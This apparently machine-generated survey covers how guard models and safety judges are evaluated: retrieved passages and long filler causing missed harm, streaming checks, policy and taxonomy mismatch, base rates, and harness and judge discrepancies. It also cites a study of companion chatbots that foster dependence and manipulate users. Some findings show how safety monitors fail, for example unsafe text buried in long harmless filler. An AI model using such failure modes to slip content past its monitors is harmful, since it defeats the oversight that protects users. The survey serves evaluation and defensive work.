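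One experiment added the five most relevant Wikipedia passages to each of 6,795 harmful questions. Five models judged every question with and without the passages: Llama Guard 2, 3 and 4, and two general OpenAI models prompted to act as guard models. On average, adding the passages changed 10.9 percent of a model's verdicts, and 72 percent of the changes were from right to wrong. Llama Guard 4 did worst, with 24 percent of its verdicts changing and about 90 percent of those changes going from right to wrong.

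To test how guard models check replies, the researchers kept each reply fixed and changed only whether the user's question came with the passages. On average, 8.4 percent of verdicts flipped. The researchers labelled 150 of these flips by hand and found that 64 percent went from right to wrong. Unlike in the checks on questions, Llama Guard 4 was the most stable of the three Llama Guards, so an adopter can't infer how a guard model will do on replies from how it does on questions.

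The added passages seem to push verdicts towards "safe". With 1,569 harmless questions, most of them written to look suspicious, about 14 percent of the verdicts on the questions flipped, but only a third of those flips were from right to wrong. The passages removed some false alarms but also caused some real harm to be missed. A single passage was enough to cause most of the flips, and randomly chosen passages also caused many.

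Two simple remedies helped only a little. More reasoning lowered the larger OpenAI model's flip rate by about 0.5 percentage points on questions and 1.5 on replies. Telling the guard models to ignore retrieved text reduced flips in several cases, but for four of the five models it raised the share of question flips that turned a correct verdict into an incorrect one. An adopter could instead send the guard model the user's original question without the documents, although the documents would then need a separate check.

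### Long inputs and truncation

Lengthening the input causes larger losses. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) placed short safe or unsafe samples inside harmless Wikipedia text and varied the total length from about 250 to 32,000 words. They tested 13 guard models, two of them at both a strict and a loose setting, for 15 sets of results. Recall on unsafe samples fell by an average of 50 percentage points. Llama Guard 3's recall fell from 66.1 percent at 250 words to 37.7 percent at 1,000 and 14.5 percent at 32,000. Recall for OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard fell much less, from 83.7 to 68.9 percent.

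Meanwhile, Llama Guard 3 became slightly better at passing safe samples, but some other models gave unreadable verdicts. With 32,000-word inputs, nearly 40 percent of outputs from WildGuard, a guard model from Ai2, did not fit its format. Chen and colleagues counted unreadable outputs as errors, but some host systems would let the samples through.

Recall fell by 18 points when copies of the unsafe sample filled the same space, compared with 51 points for harmless filler. The main problem was therefore the small share of the text that was harmful, not the length itself. Recall also fell by 33 to 41 points when the filler was real conversations, computer code or Chinese text.

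This partly conflicts with the finding by She and colleagues that extra documents add few flips, possibly because a retrieval template usually separates the user's question from the documents, whereas Chen and colleagues embedded the unsafe sample in running text. Even so, She and colleagues found that the share of Llama Guard 4's flips that went from right to wrong rose from 55 to 95 percent as the number of documents increased from one to ten.

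Truncation, in which software cuts an input down to the length a model accepts, could help or hurt, depending on what it removes. When Chen and colleagues restricted six guard models to the unsafe sample, average recall rose from 47.8 to 70.2 percent. When they restricted the models to an equal amount of random filler instead, recall fell to 24.0 percent. Software that always cuts the same end does so regardless of which part matters. *HaloGuard 1.0* points out that cutting the start loses the earlier context and cutting the end loses the newest content.

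Splitting the input is safer. Chen and colleagues divided long texts into pieces of 64 to 512 words, depending on the text's length, and flagged the whole text if any piece was unsafe. Average F1 for six guard models rose from 64.9 to 82.0. PolyGuard, which already handled long text fairly well, gained only 2 points. The method requires more model calls, and it can miss harm that no single piece contains. In the payment to the wrong account, for example, the user's instruction and the account holder's name might fall in different pieces. Overlapping pieces reduce that risk only when the relevant parts are close together. *HaloGuard 1.0* estimates that a 10,000-token input needs about four passes, using 4,096-token windows that each start 2,048 tokens after the previous one.

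### Judging a reply before it is finished

Chatbots often show a reply while they are still generating it. An adopter who wants to stop a harmful reply early must run the guard model on unfinished text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested guard models on complete replies and again after each sentence. On StreamSafe, the paper's own test set, Llama Guard 3 had an F1 of 91.8 on complete replies. When it checked sentence by sentence, it flagged 59.4 percent of the safe replies at least once.

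Part of this comes from repeated checks. If a guard model had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each check, and the checks were independent, it would flag about 40 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of safe ten-sentence replies at least once. The kind of text also matters. StreamSafe includes the model's reasoning before its answer, and on BeaverTails, an older set of replies, Llama Guard 3 flagged only 9.9 percent of safe replies at some point.

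Guard models built for unfinished text do better. Qwen3Guard's streaming version flagged 12.6 percent of the safe StreamSafe replies, compared with 45.4 percent for the standard version. *NExT-Guard* (2026) reports that its streaming guard model beat the best full-text guard models by an average of 2.2 F1 points on prompts. Partial text is therefore a problem mainly for models that weren't designed for it, though in both papers the developers tested their own models.

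A guard model can also score well on complete replies by judging only the user's prompt. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) attributes this to typical datasets, in which nearly every harmful reply is harmful from its first token. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025), a test in Southeast Asian languages, compared verdicts on replies with and without the prompt. Including a harmful prompt made a "harmful" verdict more likely, even when the reply was safe. In a system whose chatbot usually refuses harmful requests, such a guard model would block many of the refusals.

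Unfinished agent trajectories are even harder to classify. *HINTBench* cut unsafe trajectories just after the first risky action and mixed them with safe partial trajectories. The best model's average F1 fell from 80.3 on full trajectories to 64.4, and guard models mostly scored below 40. An adopter who wants to stop an agent before it does more damage should test on partial trajectories.

### Templates, precision and serving software

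Li and colleagues used their own template to try to make guard models name the cause and type of each failure, but the models followed it so poorly that the researchers left out the results. This supports the advice to keep a guard model's original template, but it doesn't show how much a stray newline or a missing role label would reduce accuracy.

Meta's test of an 8-bit version of Llama Guard 3 showed almost no loss, but it used English responses. A small change in scores could matter more on long or unfamiliar inputs, because Chen and colleagues found a smaller gap between the raw scores for "unsafe" and "safe" on those inputs.

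An adopter can check any of these changes without labelled data by measuring the flip rate, the share of messages whose verdict changes. The adopter runs the same few thousand messages through the old and new template, precision or serving engine, then reads the ones whose verdicts changed, because some flips are improvements. This check misses messages that both versions get wrong, so a flip rate of zero means only that the change caused no new errors on the messages tested.

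## Experiments that change the policy, the categories or the threshold

On the gaming platform Roblox, a player who asks another player to continue their chat in a different app breaks the rules. Most chatbots have no such rule, and none of Llama Guard 3's 14 categories covers it. Two guard models can therefore interpret such a request correctly and still return opposite verdicts, because their developers trained them on different definitions of harm. Fixing the template or the serving software wouldn't remove this difference.

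### Nine datasets under one taxonomy

*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) combined nine safety datasets into a benchmark called GuardZoo. The datasets often had different names for similar violations, and some labelled messages only as safe or unsafe, so the researchers merged the overlapping categories into 15 and relabelled all 32,460 samples. Three language models from different companies labelled each sample, and the researchers kept a label only if all three agreed on whether the sample was unsafe and which categories it violated. The models agreed on 20,133 samples, and human annotators decided the other 12,327, or 38 percent.

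All three models used the same list of categories, so different taxonomies can't explain these disputes. But even one missing category was enough for a dispute, and over a third of the unsafe samples violate several categories.

Mo and colleagues then tested guard models as released and after fine-tuning on part of GuardZoo. Category F1 in the table is the average of each category's F1 score, calculated only on unsafe samples.

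| Guard model | Safe/unsafe F1, as released | Category F1, as released | Safe/unsafe F1, fine-tuned | Category F1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 25.2 | 1.2 | 89.9 | 67.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 69.9 | 3.9 | 90.5 | 68.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 79.0 | 21.5 | 91.4 | 69.9 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 75.6 | 40.8 | 90.9 | 69.7 |

An adopter who only blocks unsafe messages might accept Llama Guard 3 8B as released, but one who sends self-harm cases to a crisis team and fraud cases to a security team could not, because the categories the model assigns are nearly always wrong under the new taxonomy.

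Fine-tuning almost erased the differences between the models. The 1-billion-parameter model scored about one point below the 8-billion one, so size was not the main obstacle. But the models also learned the style and topics of the datasets used for fine-tuning. On two datasets held out of training, the fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 8B scored only 66.1 for safe/unsafe F1 and 28.9 for category F1. An adopter who fine-tunes a guard model therefore needs examples from its own traffic as well as its own categories.

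### Rules from laws, companies and platforms

For *GuardSet-X*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took their definitions of harm from more than 150 policy documents, including regulations, company codes of conduct and social media platform rules. They extracted over 1,000 rules in eight domains, then used language models to write messages that break a rule and messages that discuss the same topic but comply. The dataset, also called Poly-Guard, is separate from the guard model PolyGuard.

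The researchers tested 19 guard models. Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 83.5 on cybersecurity but only 5.3 on rules from the EU AI Act, where it caught 3.8 percent of violations. The 3-billion-parameter Granite Guardian scored 85.0 on cybersecurity and 67.9 on the EU AI Act rules. An adopter who compared the two models only on cybersecurity would not have seen how much they differed on the EU AI Act rules.

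Upgrading to a newer version can help one adopter and harm another. F1 on the EU AI Act rules fell from 47.8 with Llama Guard 2 to 37.0 with the 8B version of Llama Guard 3 and 5.3 with Llama Guard 4. On messaging platforms' rules, it rose from 49.7 to 61.2 to 62.1 across the same three models.

These scores measure both how good a guard model is and how well its training matches a given policy. If the developer never meant to cover a particular law, a low score on it is not a defect in the ordinary sense, but an adopter who needs to enforce that law still has to know about the low score.

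### A safeguard that flagged nothing

Ben-Zion, Raffelhüschen and colleagues (*Detecting and Preventing Harmful Behaviors in AI Companions*, 2025) studied chatbots that people use for emotional support and company. They wanted to detect five kinds of behaviour: encouraging emotional dependence, violating boundaries, taking part in simulated abuse, manipulating users into staying, and discouraging human relationships. They sent 100 prompts to five chatbots and collected 498 conversations. One of the researchers, who had worked as a psychotherapist, judged 64 of the conversations inappropriate.

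SHIELD is a safeguard prompt that turns a general-purpose model into a classifier. With one of Meta's Llama 4 models, it caught 38 of the 64 inappropriate conversations and wrongly flagged 22 of 433 appropriate ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged nothing in the same role.

This looks mostly like a mismatch between Llama Guard and the task. Meta's usual categories don't cover emotional dependence or social isolation, so "safe" is often the correct answer under them. The output format was probably wrong too, because SHIELD's prompt requires either a fixed phrase meaning "no intervention" or a warning to the user, while Llama Guard usually gives a one-word verdict. Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller general-purpose model, caught half of the inappropriate conversations, so the task doesn't require a larger model.

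The difference in categories may not fully explain why Llama Guard 4 caught nothing, because some prompts tried to elicit simulated violence or illegal activities, which are closer to Meta's categories. A fairer test, which Ben-Zion and colleagues do not report, would run Llama Guard 4 in its own template, with the five behaviours as custom categories. If it still caught nothing, the model itself would be the more likely cause.

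In a test of SHIELD's prompt, recall was 59.4 percent with full category definitions, 46.9 percent with brief keywords and 29.7 percent with only the category names. An adopter who adds a category to a guard model by name alone could also lose a lot of recall.

### Giving the policy to the model as text

The main remedy for taxonomy mismatch is a guard model that takes the adopter's written policy as part of its input. The adopter can then change the rules by editing the policy instead of retraining the model.

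A model can still fail to enforce a policy even if its prompt has room for one. *DynaGuard* tested Llama Guard 3 with a custom category called "Policy Violations", which covered any breach of the supplied rules. Its F1 on DynaBench was still only about 13, similar to what Pham and colleagues found. DynaBench's rules include matters such as discounts and refunds, which are unlike the harms that Llama Guard 3 learned to detect.

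Training can teach a model to apply unfamiliar rules. DynaGuard started with about 500 handwritten rules, expanded them to 5,000 with language models, and combined them into 40,000 policies with example conversations. No rule in the 543-example test set appears in the training set. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B had an F1 of 26.7 on this test. Training on ordinary safety datasets raised it only to 33.3, while training on the policy examples raised it to 75.4. On WildGuard, an ordinary safety benchmark, safety training gave a higher F1 than policy training, 79.6 compared with 68.0. A model therefore seems to need both kinds of training.

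OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models reason about a supplied policy before giving a verdict. The company's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a "multi-policy accuracy" of 46.3 percent for the larger model. In this test, the model receives several policies at once and must classify each text correctly under all of them for its answer to count as correct.

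If the model had accuracy a on each of k policies and its errors on different policies were independent, its multi-policy accuracy would be aᵏ. A score of 46.3 percent would then mean about 86 percent accuracy per policy with five policies, or 93 percent with ten. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so an adopter can't work out from the score how often the model would be wrong on a single policy. The score is more useful for comparing models. The general-purpose model that OpenAI started from scored 32.5 percent, OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2 percent, and its internal policy-reasoning model scored 52.2 percent.

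OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can do better than gpt-oss-safeguard. Reasoning about a policy is also slow, so OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to choose which content its internal model should check.

### Each model does best on its own test

*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports that Roblox's guard model scored an F1 of 79.6 on a test of Roblox's own 25-category policy, compared with 66.3 for the general-purpose model GPT-4o and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. These results alone may not show that a model can adapt to almost any taxonomy.

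But Nandwana and colleagues had generated much of the training data from Roblox's policy document. Without that data, their model's F1 fell to 20.3, so most of its advantage came from training on this policy. On an older moderation dataset from OpenAI, Llama Guard 3 outscored their model, 79.4 to 70.3.

Models trained on many policies show a milder version of the same pattern. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether guard models can apply policies of 1 to 100 rules to records of AI agents at work. Some of its examples keep the agent's actions fixed and change only a permission, condition or exception in the policy. The wording of a rule matters because an agent whose tool call fails may have broken a rule against attempting an operation but not a rule against completing it.

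| Guard model | Accuracy on AdaGuard's test | Accuracy on DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-4B | 89.3% | 71.8% |
| DynaGuard-4B | 67.3% | 74.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |

Half of the examples in AdaGuard's test break the policy, so guessing would score 50 percent. DynaGuard's developers trained it on conversations rather than agent records, so unfamiliar rules are not the only cause of its low scores.

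The test set-up can affect results even more than the choice of model. Feng and colleagues measured an F1 of 3.7 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B on DynaBench, while Pham and colleagues reported 70.4. The two teams probably presented the policy or interpreted the verdict differently. An adopter who knows only the names of the model and the test can't tell which result to expect.

### The layout of the policy

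A policy written for people may not work as well for a model. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-as-Prompt*, tested this at Spotify on 2,115 playlist requests labelled by moderators. They gave GPT-4o-mini the same policy in several styles. The model was most accurate with a version that had sections and bullet points, and least accurate with a wordy one. Changing the file format, for example from plain text to JSON, also changed its accuracy.

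Two of the versions, one with altered punctuation and one with shorter phrasing, had almost identical average accuracy (78.90 and 78.97 percent) but led to different verdicts on some requests. A developer who checks only the average after making small edits to a policy could miss that the system now blocks different requests.

When Palla and colleagues added facts and examples to the policy, average accuracy improved, though not equally in every category. Extra information seems to help, so the poor result of the wordy version, which used more words for the same information, doesn't mean that policies should be short.

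*PolicyGuard* (Park, Kim and Shim, 2026) describes a system, unrelated to the guard model PolicyGuard-4B, that checks messages to coding agents for passwords, personal data, confidential information and attempts to manipulate the classifier. On 927 synthetic messages, the system was 96.8 percent accurate when its policy was written in ordinary prose and 90.7 percent accurate when the same content was written as JSON.

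That gap may exaggerate the benefit. The JSON version stopped fewer sensitive messages than the prose version (92.7 percent against 96.5) but also wrongly blocked fewer harmless ones (1.3 percent against 3.0). The JSON version's two rates account for only about 34 of its 86 errors. The rest may be messages it sent to human review, which the accuracy figure and the two rates could count differently. Neither study establishes one best format, so an adopter should choose by the errors that matter in its own system.

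### The model that applies the policy

Park and colleagues also gave one frozen policy to four models and ran the same 927 messages through each.

| Model | Sensitive messages stopped | Harmless messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 96.5% | 3.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 89.7% | 6.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.4% | 1.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 14.7% |

The paper's abstract gives the range across the four models as 86.4 to 96.5 percent, which leaves out Llama 3.1 8B. With that model, over a third of the sensitive messages would get through. Park and colleagues had refined the policy to correct errors that gpt-oss-safeguard made on a separate set of messages, so part of that model's lead may come from a policy fitted to it. An adopter can easily move the policy file to another model, but the test results from the first model don't apply to the second. The edits took only about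 15 minutes, and the adopter could repeat the process for the new model.

### The language of the policy

Translating a policy can change a guardrail's verdicts even when the meaning stays the same. In *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, Roya Pakzad and Daniel Nissani of Mozilla wrote 30 English questions that asylum seekers might ask, translated them into Farsi, and collected answers from three chatbots. Three guardrails then scored every answer under an English policy and its Farsi translation.

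Changing the policy's language moved Glider's score, on a scale from 0 to 4, by at least 2 points in 36 to 53 percent of cases, depending on the chatbot. GPT-5-nano's pass-or-fail verdict changed in 10 to 21 percent of cases. FlowJudge's score, on a scale from 1 to 5, moved by at least 2 points in at most 3.3 percent of cases.

FlowJudge's stability is not very reassuring, because it gave nearly every set of answers an average score above 4, and a guardrail that approves almost everything will be consistent across languages. Some of the changes in Glider's scores may be random, since Pakzad and Nissani ran it only once per policy. Scoring each answer twice under the same English policy would show how much the scores vary for reasons unrelated to language.

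Their project also includes a kind of harm that generic policies miss but a custom policy can name. Advising a political asylum seeker to contact their home country's embassy looks helpful, but it could expose them to arrest or persecution. Other rules require facts that aren't in the text, such as whether a law is still in force. Mozilla's *From Evaluation to Guardrails* describes a later workshop in which 35 participants compared judges with and without tools such as web search. The judges agreed 90 percent of the time, but searching sometimes exposed a factual error that the judge without tools had missed.

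### When only the rule changes

Researchers can test whether a model follows a policy or just recognises risky content by keeping the content fixed and changing the rule. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this with images. Its benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, has 2,000 test cases built from 265 images and 28 policies. For example, one policy allows nudity in medical education, while a family platform's policy blocks it everywhere.

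The Policy Shift Score uses pairs of cases with the same image and type of risk but opposite correct answers. A model gets credit for a pair only if both answers are right. A model that always gives the same verdict on an image, whatever the policy, scores zero. Guessing each answer at random would get about 25 percent of pairs right.

| Model | F1 | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
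| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guard model, has a slightly higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. F1 alone does not show this because, as with ATBench, a model that flagged everything would score about 67 on a balanced test.

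Song and colleagues trained their own model on matched pairs of policies. If s₊ is the model's score for "unsafe" under the policy that blocks an image, and s₋ is its score under the policy that allows it, the training adds the penalty

max(0, m − (s₊ − s₋)).

The penalty disappears once the blocking policy's score is higher by at least the margin m. Without the penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model's F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2. Policies outside the training set were still harder, with an F1 of 67.0 compared with 86.8 for policies in it.

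This evidence covers images and short, structured English policies, so the scores may not hold for text. An adopter can still use the method for text by writing two versions of a rule that differ in one exception and checking whether the guard model's verdict changes when it should.

### Why a good classifier can produce mostly false alarms

Even if the policy matches perfectly, a guard model's results depend on how common unsafe messages are. Let b be the share of messages that are unsafe, r the recall, and f the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe messages that the model wrongly flags. Then

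precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b)).

Suppose a guard model has 95 percent recall and a 2 percent false-positive rate. The table shows its results on 100,000 messages. The middle row uses the unsafe share from Chu and colleagues' dataset.

| Share unsafe | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47,500 | 1,000 | 98% | 96 |
| 7.18% | 6,821 | 1,856 | 79% | 86 |
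| 0.5% | 475 | 1,990 | 19% | 32 |

The model and its threshold are the same in every row. On a balanced test set, nearly every flag is correct, but if 0.5 percent of messages are unsafe, about four in five flags are false alarms. SHIELD's precision of 63 percent was measured on a test set in which 12.9 percent of conversations were inappropriate. If only 1 percent of conversations were inappropriate, the same recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 11 percent.

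The false-positive rate may also change in a host system. Benchmarks such as GuardSet-X include safe messages that resemble unsafe ones, so the rate could fall if everyday messages are easier to recognise as safe. Unusual but harmless messages, such as questions about drug doses in a hospital, could make it rise.

A threshold copied from a model card reflects the test's mix of messages and the developer's view of which errors are worse. If a score is well calibrated on a test set where half the messages are unsafe, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1 that a message is unsafe. If only 0.5 percent of the adopter's messages are unsafe and nothing else differs, the odds fall to 9 × 0.005/0.995, or about 0.045, which is a chance of about 4 percent. A message would need a score of 0.995 to have an even chance of being unsafe.

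That correction works only if the score was calibrated. Kang and colleagues did not use token probabilities to evaluate guard models because they saw no clear evidence that those probabilities are calibrated. Adopters should therefore choose a threshold by measuring errors on their own traffic.

In the 0.5 percent case, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 2 percent to about 0.48 percent for half the flags to be correct, even if recall stayed at 95 percent. A company that blocks messages automatically may raise the threshold that far and accept lower recall, while one that sends flags to human reviewers may prefer higher recall with more false alarms.

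Measuring recall takes the most work. If one message in 200 is unsafe, an adopter would have to label about 10,000 randomly chosen messages to find 50 unsafe ones. It can reduce the work by labelling more of the high-scoring messages and weighting the results to match ordinary traffic, but it still has to label some low-scoring ones, because those include the harmful messages that the guard model misses. The adopter also needs to recheck the threshold whenever it edits the policy, since new wording can change the scores.

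## Comparisons of evaluation harnesses that run the same test

XSTest is a set of 450 prompts, 250 of which are harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as where to "shoot a good photo". Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* used it to test guard models, which had to label each prompt safe or unsafe, and scored them by F1. Inspect Evals' *XSTest*, from a community collection of tests for Inspect, sends the prompts to a chat model. A second model decides whether each reply is a refusal, and the score is the share of prompts refused. Both uses are reasonable, but a reader who sees only an XSTest score of 90 can't tell whether a guard model classified the prompts well or a chat model refused 90% of them.

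Most disagreements between harnesses are harder to spot, because the harnesses appear to measure the same thing.

### What a benchmark leaves open

A multiple-choice benchmark fixes the questions and the right answers, but the harness's developers still have to choose how to label the options, how to word the instructions and whether to put worked examples before the question.

It also reads the model's answer either from generated text or from probabilities. Log-likelihood scoring, which uses probabilities, picks the option that is the most probable continuation of the question. For a question q and an option made of tokens a₁ to aₙ, one common score is

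(1/n) × Σ log p(aᵢ | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁),

where the sum runs over the option's tokens. Dividing by n keeps long options from losing merely because they contain more tokens.

Harnesses also need rules for runs that crash, replies the code can't parse, and prompts too long for the model. They can count such a case as wrong, leave it out of the average, or retry it.

### A survey of code in 50 repositories

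Masters, Liu and Albrecht (2026) read the code of 50 repositories to see how they handle these cases. Their paper, *Rollout Cards*, also proposes a format for publishing the records behind a score. The repositories included general harnesses, agent benchmarks and training frameworks. Each had to be active within the past year, produce a number that a paper might cite, and compute that number in its own code. The researchers fixed one version of each in April 2026 and linked every finding to specific lines of code.

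None of the 50 repositories shows the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs next to its headline score. Eleven let serious failures change the score silently, 31 drop failures without a visible count, and nine log them elsewhere. One repository appears in two groups because its tests handle failures differently. Inspect, one of the better ones, stops on an error by default, but an adopter who turns that setting off gets no count of errors by type.

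The researchers picked the repositories by hand, so these numbers don't estimate how common the problem is in general. Masters and colleagues also list 37 discrepancies between reporting rules, of which 22 affect task scores and the rest affect cost or timing. Only five of the 37 come from applying different rules to exactly the same output. The others are weaker evidence because something besides the rule may have changed.

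They looked at four benchmarks in more detail:

- SWE-bench tests whether an AI agent can fix real software faults. If a test run times out, the official harness counts a failure. Two agent programs, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent, can leave the task out of the submitted file, which shrinks the denominator. A fourth implementation may recover by retrying.
- GPQA consists of hard multiple-choice science questions. Some harnesses search generated text for an answer, while lm-evaluation-harness compares likelihoods.
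- MATH requires a written answer. If the reference is ½ and the model writes 0.5, a language model acting as judge may accept it where a rule that compares symbols may not.
- MMLU prompts can exceed a small model's limit. Both lm-evaluation-harness and Hugging Face's lighteval cut off the beginning and record the result as complete.

### One hedged answer

Suppose the right answer to a GPQA question is C, and the model replies that both B and C are defensible but C seems more likely. OpenAI's simple-evals searches for an answer in a fixed format, finds none and gives the model zero. lm-evaluation-harness compares the probabilities of the options instead of using a written reply, so it probably marks the model right. Masters and colleagues report that lighteval marks the model wrong.

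They describe this as three different accuracies, but two of the three outcomes are zero. The lighteval code they cite also deals with empty replies after a failed request, which is a different problem from hedging. The example is better evidence that likelihood scoring and generated-text scoring give different results. If a model hedged on 10 percent of questions and ranked the right option first in 60 percent of those, its accuracy would be 6 percentage points higher under likelihood scoring than under a harness that marked every hedge wrong.

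Even a single repository can treat unclear answers in opposite ways. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, simple-evals labels unreadable responses as "not attempted" and excludes them from one of its accuracy figures. A model that hedged on every difficult question could score very high on that figure.

### Why failures must stay visible

Suppose a harness sends 100 harmful requests to a chatbot and gets 24 harmful replies, 56 harmless replies and 20 crashes. The harmful rate is 24 percent if the crashes count as harmless and 30 percent (24/80) if they are dropped. If no runs had crashed, the rate could have been anywhere from 24 to 44 percent, depending on what those 20 runs would have produced. Readers need the number of crashes to work out this range, and "24 percent" alone gives them no reason to suspect a fault.

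Truncated prompts are harder to notice because the model still returns an answer. Suppose a model gets 80 percent of complete questions right but only 25 percent of truncated ones, and the harness truncates one prompt in ten. The overall score is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 25 = 74.5 percent, which looks like the score of a slightly weaker model. An adopter might replace the model instead of correcting the harness's length setting.

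According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, government institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore ran the same arithmetic test on the same model in 2024, with the same number of worked examples, and got different results. They debugged the problem together and traced the difference to output parsing and token limits.

### The MMLU dispute

The best-known disagreement arose in 2023 over the Open LLM Leaderboard, Hugging Face's public ranking of models. Meta's LLaMA-65B scored 63.7 on MMLU with evaluation code from Berkeley but 48.8 with lm-evaluation-harness. Masters and colleagues attribute the gap to prompt templates and answer extraction. Falcon-40B's gap was 10.5 points, so adding a constant to every score would not have fixed the comparison. The leaderboard has since changed its methods, and lm-evaluation-harness now has at least 12 variants of MMLU. *Every Eval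 Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) keeps both LLaMA scores in a shared database with the settings that produced them. Large gaps remain. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, the score that Qwen2.5-72B's developers reported differs from the leaderboard's by about 22 points.

### Scoring the same outputs again

Reading the code of two harnesses can show that their scores may differ. Someone has to run them to learn how large the difference is and whether it changes the ranking of the models. The easiest way is to apply different scoring rules to saved outputs, as Masters and colleagues did for several benchmarks.

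| Benchmark | What changed | Effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Code that runs the scoring or extracts answers | 1.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Whether missing patches count as failures | 2.3 |
| BrowseComp (web research) | Whether a rule or a language model grades answers | 4.2 |
| τ-bench (customer-service tools) | Whether the grader checks the final database or the tool calls | 16.9 |
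| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | Whether a pass means above the median or a gold medal | 20.9 |

The τ-bench change reversed the ranking of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The SWE-bench result is less dramatic than the 15.6-point gap in the list of discrepancies, which is between two different agent programs. That gap was still 13.3 points after missing patches were excluded for both programs.

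The small effect on GPQA suggests that differences in extraction code often matter little. It doesn't settle the hedging example, though, because likelihood scores can't be calculated from saved text without running the model again.

### Running the models again

In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) ran 12 models on 3,679 questions from four multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU and TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Each model answered every question under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method. The model weights and questions stayed the same, and the software always picked the most likely token, so random sampling can't explain the differences in results between combinations.

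The top model under the reference settings, gemma4-31b, scored between 31 and 89 percent. The smallest range for any model was about 18 points. Parupudi also varied one choice at a time and measured the share of questions that a model got right under every setting of that choice. This share averaged 60 percent for option order, 40 percent for prompt format and 31 percent for scoring method, so the scoring method mattered most.

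The comparison may overstate the effect of likelihood scoring. Parupudi's two likelihood settings don't depend on the order of the options, which implies that the model never sees the list. Completing a sentence is a different task from picking among four visible answers. On MMLU, lm-evaluation-harness instead compares the probabilities of the letters A to D, so its scores may not vary as much.

Two of the 12 models came first in 24 of the 26 settings, with median leads of about 182 and 99 questions. Two others came first once each, by margins of one and three questions. One of these four winners, mixtral-8x7b, was eleventh under the reference settings. An adopter choosing the best model would therefore usually have picked one of the same two, but comparisons between models ranked next to each other are much less reliable.

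### Safety tests with different judges

Many safety tests send a chatbot a harmful request and use a judge model, rather than an answer key, to decide whether the reply is harmful. The judge and its instructions are therefore part of the test.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) scored replies to the prompts from five such benchmarks with all five judging methods. They tested 13 open models, generated each reply once and gave the same text to every judge. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own method rated about 97 percent of replies unsafe, while the other four rated about 45, 35, 29 and 12 percent unsafe.

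These methods apply different standards. ForbiddenQuestions counts almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench, which gave the lowest rate, requires specific harmful details. Each may measure its own standard accurately, but their unsafe rates aren't comparable.

Changing the judging method generally moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points for judging methods and 9.9 points for prompts. The pattern held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call it suggestive. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but the rank of one model fine-tuned for finance varied by nine positions. Adopters often use fine-tuned models like this one, so a ranking from a single harness may be least reliable for the models they use.

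Agreement also depended on the type of harm. The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had six models answer the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used test of harmful compliance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the replies under each of 12 sets of instructions, which used the same definition of harm and differed only in wording.

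DeepSeek V3's harmful rate ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 percent, while GPT-4.1's varied by 2.1 percentage points. The average range was 13.4 points. Most of this variation came from small changes in phrasing, such as calling the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist" instead of a "senior AI safety evaluator", though other words changed too.

Copyright requests account for much of the instability. Their harmful rate moved by 39.6 points, compared with at most 5.4 for any other category. They make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they alone could move the overall rate by about 10 points. The rates for chemical weapons and cybercrime moved by about 4 points each, so an adopter worried about either can rely more on the result for that category than on the overall score.

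The order of the models was fairly stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 means identical order. DeepSeek V3 always ranked least safe. GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were closer together, swapped places under different instructions in 84 percent of resampled versions of the test.

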